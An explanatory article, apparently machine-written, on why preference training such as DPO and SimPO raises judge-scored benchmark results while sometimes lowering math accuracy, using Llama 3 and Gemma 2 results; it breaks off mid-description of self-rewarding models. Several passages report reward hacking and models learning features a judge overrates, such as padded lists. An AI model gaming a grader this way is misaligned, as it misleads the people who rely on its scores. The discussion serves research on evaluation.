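# Gains on judge-scored tasks and losses on objectively graded tasks after training on AI feedback

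## How judge-scored and objectively graded tests work

Many developers finish a language model by training it on AI feedback. A second model compares or scores the first model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. This usually raises scores on open-ended tests that a language model also grades. On tests with an answer key, the results vary, and scores sometimes fall. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a training run that raised the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, from 26.0 to 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to everyday instructions. The same run cut the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 78.5% to 57.4%.

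The model may have become worse at arithmetic as a result of becoming better at conversation, which is the most obvious explanation for the two scores. But the scores are measured in very different ways, and the same pattern could appear if the model had learned to please the grader, or if the script that marks the math test had missed correct answers. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the training rewards and how each test is scored.

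### The training chain

A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't necessarily answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. Later work followed the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To build them, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

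After SFT, developers collect pairs of answers. They sample several answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Meng and colleagues sampled five per prompt, taking the prompts from a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback. People or a model then judge which answers are better. For InstructGPT, human labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. AI feedback instead uses a model, either an LLM judge, which follows written instructions and picks the better of two answers, or a reward model, which has learned from earlier preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Meng and colleagues used reward models, first PairRM and later the stronger ArmoRM. They kept the highest-scoring of the five answers as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the other three.

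A finished pair records which answer won but not why. If the winners tend to be more accurate but also longer or with more headings, the model can learn to produce length and headings as well as accuracy.

The older way of using the pairs is reinforcement learning. Developers fit a reward model *r* to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

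$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance. The model in training, known as the policy, then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly shortened, the goal is

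$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. Far away from those, a high reward may reflect a good answer or an error in the reward model, and optimization pursues both alike. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count this "reward hacking" among the common difficulties of the reinforcement learning stage.

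Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the problem above: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the policy. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula the prompt term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs and the two models:

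$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Δ<sub>w</sub> is for the preferred answer and Δ<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, and the fraction inside each shows how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference model did. Before training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on a pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, with β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 1 and the loss drops to about 0.31. With a larger β, the loss would already be near zero at that point and there would be little pressure to move further, so β keeps the policy close to the reference. Every update pushes the probability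 of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with more force on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so training can widen the gap by making the rejected answer much less likely even as the preferred answer also becomes less likely. Meng and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why math scores fall after preference optimization (the family of methods that includes DPO and SimPO), since changing a single digit can make a correct arithmetic answer wrong. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and so has more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates.

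### Tests that a language model grades

LLM judges are used to evaluate models as well as to train them. A judge-scored task is open-ended and has no answer key. The model might have to write a travel post or explain an economic idea to a child, and a language model then rates the response or picks the better of two. When responses are compared with those of a fixed baseline, the score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Research on preference optimization relies mostly on three such tests.

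| Test | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 mostly technical queries | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the judge receives both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average over all prompts is the win rate, so GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50 against itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a version that uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Llama 3's scores of 26.0 and 53.7 are length-controlled win rates. Taken at face value, 53.7 means that GPT-4 Turbo rates an 8-billion-parameter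 model's answers slightly above its own at equal length, which suggests that the score measures something narrower than general ability.

Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a site where people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 queries from the site and had GPT-4 Turbo score them for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They then chose 500 queries, two from each of 250 high-scoring topic clusters. The judge first writes its own answer to a query, then rates which of two replies is better on a five-point scale. It grades each pair twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

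MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of these tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with ten questions in each of eight categories, from roleplay to coding, and a follow-up to each question. GPT-4 grades both turns, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. With so few questions, small differences in score mean little, and Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores barely differed between the training methods they compared.

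The case for LLM judges rests on their agreement with people. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict which answer people will like, but weaker evidence that it can tell which answer is correct. On ten math questions, each run in both answer orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials, though it could solve at least one of the problems, an elementary one, when asked separately. Putting a reference solution in the prompt cut the failures to 3. MT-Bench's math questions have definite answers, but they still count as judge-scored because a model grades the responses.

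### Tests with an answer key

In an objectively graded task, a program can check the model's answer against a key, a rule or a set of test cases. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including 14,079 in the test set. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for graduate and medical licensing exams. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example question with four descriptions of bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The model earns the point only if its answer exactly matches the correct option, the red-brown volatile liquid. The usual prompt, as in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), is "five-shot", meaning that the model sees five solved questions before the one it must answer.

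The grade-school math problems come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) assembled for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes several steps of simple arithmetic. The model writes out its working, and a script extracts the final number and marks the answer correct if it equals the key, without grading the working.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so checking an answer means comparing two numbers. The two papers from each year have 30 problems in total, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. For this reason, developers often average the results of many attempts at each problem.

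The main task in *LiveCodeBench* (2024) is to write a program that solves a contest problem. The grader runs the program on test cases and passes it only if every output is correct. The benchmark keeps adding new problems, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two kinds of test also differ in structure. Judge-scored tests spread a few hundred questions over a very wide range of topics, while MMLU, which is objectively graded, has a median of more than 170 questions per subject. The choice of baseline can also affect a judge-scored result, because a judge may prefer answer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Where a judge's instructions leave the criteria open, its own leanings determine them. Grading against an answer key avoids these problems but checks very little of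 each response, so a correct result in an unexpected format scores the same as a wrong one.

The two kinds of score can diverge even without preference training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning on nearly 80 times as much text brought MMLU accuracy to 47.1%, about ten points higher, but the MT-Bench score was almost the same, at 6.00.

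### Three explanations for the gap

Concern about these losses predates AI feedback. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that reinforcement learning had lowered results on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. People provided all the preference labels in that work. AI judges spread from 2023 on. *FairJudge* (2026) traces their development from MT-Bench and models trained to judge, such as JudgeLM and PandaLM, to judges that grade against explicit rubrics, such as Prometheus. By 2024, Feuer and colleagues observed, many papers on new training methods reported little besides judge-scored results. Stronger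 models have long since superseded Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, so scores from those years are now useful only for showing how a model changed during a training run.

Judge exploitation means that the policy raises its score through features the judge rewards, without improving its answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list before the original, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. If padded answers win more comparisons, training will produce padding. A gain of this sort should shrink when a different judge compares the same answers, when people with time to check the facts compare them, or when the suspect feature is removed. It should be largest when the training and test judges have the same biases. Exploitation alone should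 not reduce math accuracy, since a model can learn to pad its essays without getting worse at arithmetic, so a drop in accuracy must have another explanation.

In a real tradeoff, a model improves on open-ended tasks but loses ability elsewhere. This can happen because the same weights handle both, and preference data with little math in it does nothing to preserve math ability during training. If the tradeoff is real, the gain should persist under a different judge. The loss should persist under a different prompt and grading script, and should appear on several tests of the same skill. It should also grow as training moves the model further from its starting point, and shrink when developers mix in training data that exercises the affected skill. InstructGPT fits the last prediction. Mixing in pretraining updates reversed most of the losses, though some remained on DROP, SQuAD and translation.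 A heavier KL penalty never brought full recovery on DROP and SQuAD, and it lowered reward considerably. Labelers liked the models trained with pretraining updates about as much as those trained without them, which suggests that a loss can be real even when the gain doesn't require it.

The remaining possibility is a measurement artifact, an apparent gain or loss caused by prompts, answer extraction, noise or scoring rules. Preference training changes how a model writes, and a script that looks for the final number in one place may miss it in another. The evaluation set-up can change scores considerably even without further training. Meng and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 68.7% on GSM8K under one evaluation procedure and 78.5% under another. If a loss is an artifact, it should change size or vanish when testers switch the prompt or the extraction rule, and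 a person who reads the failed answers should find correct ones among them. If the loss is noise, it should disappear with more questions or more attempts. Artifacts can also create apparent gains. If the original model lost points for bad formatting, training that only fixes the format looks like new ability.

These explanations can all apply to the same training run. A rise of 28 points on AlpacaEval 2 may be partly better writing and partly features that the judge overrates, and a fall of 21 points in math may be partly forgetting and partly the grader's failure to find the answer in the text. Meng and colleagues suggested both kinds of cause for falling math scores in general. The training data and settings might be responsible, or there might be a mismatch in the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Showing that half the gain comes from style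 would not establish that the math loss is real, and checking the math answers by hand would not show whether the essays had improved.

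## SimPO on Llama 3 and Gemma 2

The training run that lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's math score by 21 points used SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a variant of DPO without a reference model. Meng and colleagues later repeated the run at lower learning rates and applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model of similar size. At half the learning rate, Llama 3 kept two thirds of its AlpacaEval 2 gain and nearly all of its original math score. Gemma 2 gained 21 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost almost nothing on either objectively graded test.

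### The loss and the data

DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. When the finished model writes, however, only its own probabilities matter. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found, the policy gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO makes that average the reward:

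$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. Write *r<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred answer's reward and *r<sub>l</sub>* for the rejected answer's. Putting these into the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracting a margin γ gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)\big]$$

SimPO divides an answer's total log-probability by its length because every extra token lowers that total. Without the division, a long preferred answer starts at a disadvantage, and training compensates by raising the probability of long sequences in general. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from a run on Mistral 7B, the LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and answers grew by a quarter, often through repetition.

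The margin, γ, sets how far the preferred answer's reward must exceed the other's. If both answers have the same reward, the loss is 0.69 with no margin and 1.62 with γ at 1.4, so training pushes harder on these pairs than DPO would. With a larger margin, the model ranked more unseen pairs correctly. But as the margin grew, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less likely.

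This loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from an objective like the one behind DPO, but with the KL penalty replaced by a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy's choices. The best policy is then proportional to exp(*r*/α), where α is the weight of the bonus, and doesn't depend on the reference model's probabilities. Length normalization and the margin are practical additions that the derivation doesn't supply. They also tried the entropy version as online reinforcement learning, on a summarization task with three Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 1e-6, all three over-optimized, raising the reward model's score at the expense of the summaries. The version with a KL penalty stayed stable at that rate. SimPO trains on a fixed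 set of pairs, which probably protects it to some degree, but it still relies heavily on the learning rate to limit drift, which other methods control with a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues list a small learning rate first among the things that keep SimPO from forgetting.

The SimPO paper trained models in two settings. In the Base setting, it fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then trained it on the existing answer pairs in UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setting, it started from a released chat model and trained it on ranked pairs of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached an LC win rate of 44.7 with PairRM as the ranker and 53.7 with the stronger ArmoRM, though β and γ also changed. Math accuracy also fell less with the better labels. Under one evaluation procedure, GSM8K accuracy after SimPO was 50.7% with PairRM's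 labels and 55.7% with ArmoRM's. Switching to ArmoRM's labels improved DPO's accuracy by about as much.

### The learning-rate sweep

After Meng and colleagues released the Llama 3 model, users reported that it had become worse at GSM8K and MMLU. The team trained it again with smaller learning rates, so that each update changed the weights less. They scored all versions with ZeroEval, a test suite that gives the model no solved examples.

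| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Training at a learning rate of 5e-7 raises the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 18.6 points, which is 67% of the 27.7-point gain at double that rate. MMLU rises slightly, and GSM8K falls by 1.5 points. That drop is about 20 answers on a test of about 1,300 problems, so it could be due to chance. Doubling the learning rate adds 9.1 points to the win rate but lowers GSM8K by another 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. The MMLU loss from the original model almost disappears under a different scoring method.

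Meng and colleagues call this a trade-off between chat benchmarks and the others, but the loss in math looks more like a sudden drop than a gradual decline. If the GSM8K score had fallen in proportion to the gain in win rate, the run at 5e-7 would have lost about 14 points. The table has only one run per learning rate and none between 5e-7 and 1e-6, so it doesn't show how much more win rate could have been gained before the drop.

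The loss at the highest learning rate is probably not just an artifact of ZeroEval's test procedure. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, tests GSM8K differently, with five solved examples in the prompt. Under that procedure, the released recipe lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 55.7%, a fall of 13 points, compared with 21 points on ZeroEval.

The gain is harder to interpret. The released model's answers were slightly shorter than the original's, so padding doesn't explain it, but formatting might explain some of it. Meng and colleagues give an example of a strong answer from a Llama 3 SimPO model, a reply to a question about which language Argentinians speak. They prefer it to GPT-4 Turbo's reply because it is better formatted and easier to read. A reader may well agree, but that kind of improvement has little to do with arithmetic, so it is not surprising that a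 model can get most of it without a change in its math score.

### Other training methods

SimPO was not the only method that lowered math scores. Meng and colleagues trained four models with nine preference methods and tuned each method's hyperparameters. The table shows four of these methods, all using PairRM's labels in the Instruct setting. KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. ORPO combines a preference loss with an SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. Each cell gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by GSM8K accuracy measured with the leaderboard's procedure.

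| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4 / 28.1 | 17.1 / 40.5 | 6.2 / 46.3 | 26.0 / 68.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 21.8 | 26.8 / 40.3 | 18.2 / 38.7 | 40.3 / 49.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 22.2 | 32.1 / 35.3 | 22.0 / 31.5 | 44.7 / 50.7 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 38.5 | 24.5 / 38.8 | 14.2 / 39.0 | 33.1 / 57.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 42.2 | 24.5 / 36.9 | 12.2 / 50.0 | 28.5 / 64.6 |

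SimPO lowered GSM8K accuracy on all four models. DPO lowered it on three and barely changed it on Mistral Instruct. But on Mistral Base, KTO raised accuracy by 10 points and ORPO by 14, and both also raised the win rate, so a better chat score doesn't require a worse math score. On Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 51.7 to 60.7. The average over six objectively graded tests fell by less than two points because gains on other tests offset most of the math loss.

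Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score fell 19 points after DPO and 18 points after SimPO. Since DPO uses a reference model, SimPO's lack of one can't be the main reason for the loss.

Meng and colleagues suspected that ORPO's SFT term preserved math accuracy, so they added one to SimPO. On Llama 3 Instruct with ArmoRM's labels, the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering about two thirds of what SimPO had lost, but cut the LC win rate from 53.7 to 41.4. Lowering the learning rate to 5e-7 worked better. The win rate was 44.6 with almost no loss in math accuracy, though that run's GSM8K score comes from ZeroEval.

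The SFT term also lowered the LC win rate in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). ORPO, run on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been through SFT, reached 24.1 without the term and 13.4 with it. The term's benefit for math is less consistent. RRHF, another method in Meng and colleagues' comparison, also includes an SFT term, but it lowered Mistral Base's GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8%. KTO has no such term and raised the same model's score.

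Comparisons between methods also depend on tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method's settings with the same kind of search, DPO, IPO (a related pairwise method), SimPO and ORPO all scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the differences between methods in Meng and colleagues' table may therefore come from their choice of settings rather than the loss functions.

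### A rerun with the opposite result

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B from the pretrained model, using UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training, as in the Base setting. SimPO raised the LC win rate from 6.8% to 19.7%, a gain close to the original one. But it also raised GSM8K accuracy from 49.2% to 52.5%, whereas Meng and colleagues had seen it fall from 46.3% to 31.5%. DPO raised GSM8K accuracy to 55.0%. ORPO, which had improved math on this model in the earlier study, lowered it to 44.4%.

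The math loss on Llama 3 Base did not replicate, and neither did the ranking of the methods. Training settings, the evaluation, or both may explain the difference. Qu and colleagues also tested the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released and report "highly similar results". If they mean similar to their own reruns, the published drop on this model came largely from how Meng and colleagues ran the test. A mismatched chat template, which Meng and colleagues had named as a possible cause, could produce such a drop. The rerun doesn't cover Llama 3 Instruct, where the loss appeared under two procedures and nearly vanished at a lower learning rate.

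Qu and colleagues also reran Arena-Hard on the released Base checkpoints. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original, a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Llama 3 8B Base checkpoint | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 |

With the new judge, all eight preference-trained checkpoints score below the SFT model they started from. This reversal would be expected if the original gain came from exploiting the first judge, but it comes almost entirely from the SFT model, whose score rose eightfold while the DPO and SimPO scores hardly moved. The SFT score could have risen because the two judges score answers differently or because the two teams prompted the SFT model differently. Qu and colleagues conclude only that scores from the two set-ups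 may not be comparable. The result casts doubt on the gain on Llama 3 Base but doesn't show that it was false.

### Gemma 2 9B

For Gemma 2, Meng and colleagues built the data as they had for Llama 3 Instruct, with ArmoRM as the ranker.

| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
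| SimPO, learning rate 6e-7 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate 8e-7 (released) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

Gemma 2's win rate rose by 21 points, while its GSM8K and MMLU scores each changed by about half a point. A learning rate of 1e-6 lowered Llama 3's math score by a quarter but left Gemma 2's GSM8K accuracy unchanged. DPO did not hurt Gemma 2 either, so the difference seems to come from the model, not the training method.

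Meng and colleagues also entered the released model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma 2 9B, and as of September 16, 2024, it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Since these voters had no part in the training or in AlpacaEval 2, their votes are good evidence that at least part of the gain reflected more than the judge's particular preferences.

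However, the votes don't support the full size of the gain. Taken literally, a score of 72.4 means that a 9-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4 Turbo almost three times out of four at equal length. Moving from 36th to 25th place is a much smaller improvement. Voters can favor attractive formatting, just as a judge can, so agreement between the two doesn't prove the answers became more accurate.

### Forgetting and missing math data

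Meng and colleagues offered several explanations for the math losses but didn't test them separately. The learning-rate sweep suggests forgetting, in which large updates overwrite abilities that the preference data doesn't exercise.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found the same pattern in ordinary SFT as with SimPO, where the last few points gained on a new task came with larger losses elsewhere. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks with different learning rates and batch sizes, and measured how much the model kept of nine older skills, including math and coding. On a chemistry task, settings chosen by the new task's score alone did 2.2 points better on that task, but 7.1 points worse on the older skills, than settings chosen by both. On a tool-use task, a gentler setting scored one point lower on the new skill and nine points higher on the old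 ones.

Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss was on tests that require a written answer, such as math, code and instruction following, while multiple-choice scores held fairly steady. This fits Llama 3's sharper fall on GSM8K, but leaves open whether such a model has lost knowledge or only become worse at expressing it. A low learning rate does not always prevent losses. The best SFT setting they found for bar exam questions raised scores on those questions by 23.3 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9. They did not study DPO or SimPO, and list preference optimization as an open question.

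A shortage of math in the preference data could make forgetting worse, but it can't fully explain it. The Llama 3 sweep used the same data throughout, yet the drop ranged from under one point to 21. Gemma 2 was trained on prompts from the same source and lost nothing. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on Mistral Base, KTO and ORPO raised math scores while DPO lowered them, all with the same UltraFeedback data.

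Training on math preferences doesn't guarantee better math either. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), a study of preference training for mathematical reasoning, includes ordinary DPO as a baseline. DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 62.3% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, and from 88.3% to 27.3% for a fine-tuned Qwen2 7B model. On the same Qwen2 model, a variant that compares individual reasoning steps instead of whole solutions kept accuracy about the same. This suggests that the way preference training treats long solutions can reduce math accuracy even when the preferences are about math.

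### When preferred answers become less likely

One way this could happen is that the preferred answer loses probability during training. Meng and colleagues credit this observation to *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) and illustrate it with the answers "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", which differ in a single token.

The two answers are identical up to the last digit, so the shared tokens cancel in the DPO loss, leaving only the probabilities of "4" and "5". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model starts at 90% for "4" and 5% for "5", and that training moves these to 60% and 0.1%. The preferred digit goes from 18 times as likely as the rejected one to 600 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.53. With β at 2.5 and γ at 1.4, the values for the first Llama 3 Instruct run, the SimPO loss falls from 0.67 to 0.15. Both losses improve even though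 the model now gives the right answer 60% of the time instead of 90%. The lost probability has moved to other tokens, which the pair gives no information about.

The arithmetic shows that the loss allows this outcome, but not that training will produce it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how training can lead to it. A language model represents each possible next token as a vector, and a token becomes more likely as the model's internal state aligns with its vector. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference may point towards some third token. The vectors for two digits are plausibly similar enough for this to happen.

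They demonstrated the effect by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while "Yes", among other words, became more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to as little as 39% and made "No" and "Never" more likely. The effect can also do practical harm. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers as data. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

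For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

*H<sub>w</sub>* and *H<sub>l</sub>* are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer. The first term grows when the model represents the two answers similarly. In tests on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the SimPO runs, groups of pairs with higher scores consistently lowered the likelihood of preferred answers more, and groups with low scores raised it.

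The same tests weaken the "2 + 2" account, in which Pal and colleagues suggested that the danger lies in pairs with few differences in wording. When Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by that measure, it didn't predict which pairs would lower the likelihood of preferred answers. Similarity inside the model matters, but counting changed tokens doesn't measure it.

Falling likelihood is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers fell dramatically after DPO, and links this to the answers' similar meanings. It is much less certain that this fall causes the math losses. It is often harmless, since the probability may move to other good answers, and Razin and colleagues point out that models trained this way usually improve. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making preferred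 answers more likely did not reliably improve a model's win probability, and that the best results often came at middling likelihoods. That finding concerns general answer quality, though, and may not apply to math, because a math solution has far fewer acceptable alternatives than an essay.

The best support for this explanation is that adding an SFT term, which directly raises the likelihood of preferred answers, recovered much of SimPO's math loss. But the term also restrains training in general, as the lower win rate shows, so reduced forgetting could explain the recovery equally well. A cleaner test would remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores, keep the learning rate at 1e-6, and check whether GSM8K accuracy recovers. In the refusal experiment, this kind of filtering worked better than adding an SFT term.

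### Why Llama 3 and Gemma 2 might differ

Meng and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in some underlying property, but they don't identify it. One candidate is the length of pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which a longer pretraining run leaves a model more easily damaged by later changes to its weights. Its theory predicts the worst damage when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining data. This explanation fits the direction of the difference between the models, since Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion. But the models also differ in architecture, data and chat training, so comparing only these two can't show which difference matters.

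A simpler possibility is that Gemma 2's scores also drop sharply, but at a higher learning rate. The same nominal rate can affect different networks differently, and Meng and colleagues tried nothing above 1e-6 on Gemma 2. At that rate, all four of its scores were slightly lower than at 8e-7. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they could also be the start of a decline. Runs at two or four times the rate would show which. Measuring how far the weights move might not replace those runs, because Joshi and colleagues tracked that distance in their SFT experiments and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

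## Models trained on their own judgments

SimPO's training pairs came from a separate reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had the model grade its own answers. Two rounds of training on those grades raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 2 70B, an older and larger Meta model, from 9.9% to 20.4%. MMLU accuracy stayed at 69%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Later runs of the same kind mostly left objectively graded scores flat, whereas SimPO's math score fell 21 points, so the two results need different explanations.

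### The loop

Yuan and colleagues started by training the pretrained model on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The first set, 3,200 good answers, taught the model to respond to instructions. The second, 1,630 examples of grading, taught it to judge answers. Each grading example has a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

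After SFT on both sets, each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the average becomes the answer's score.
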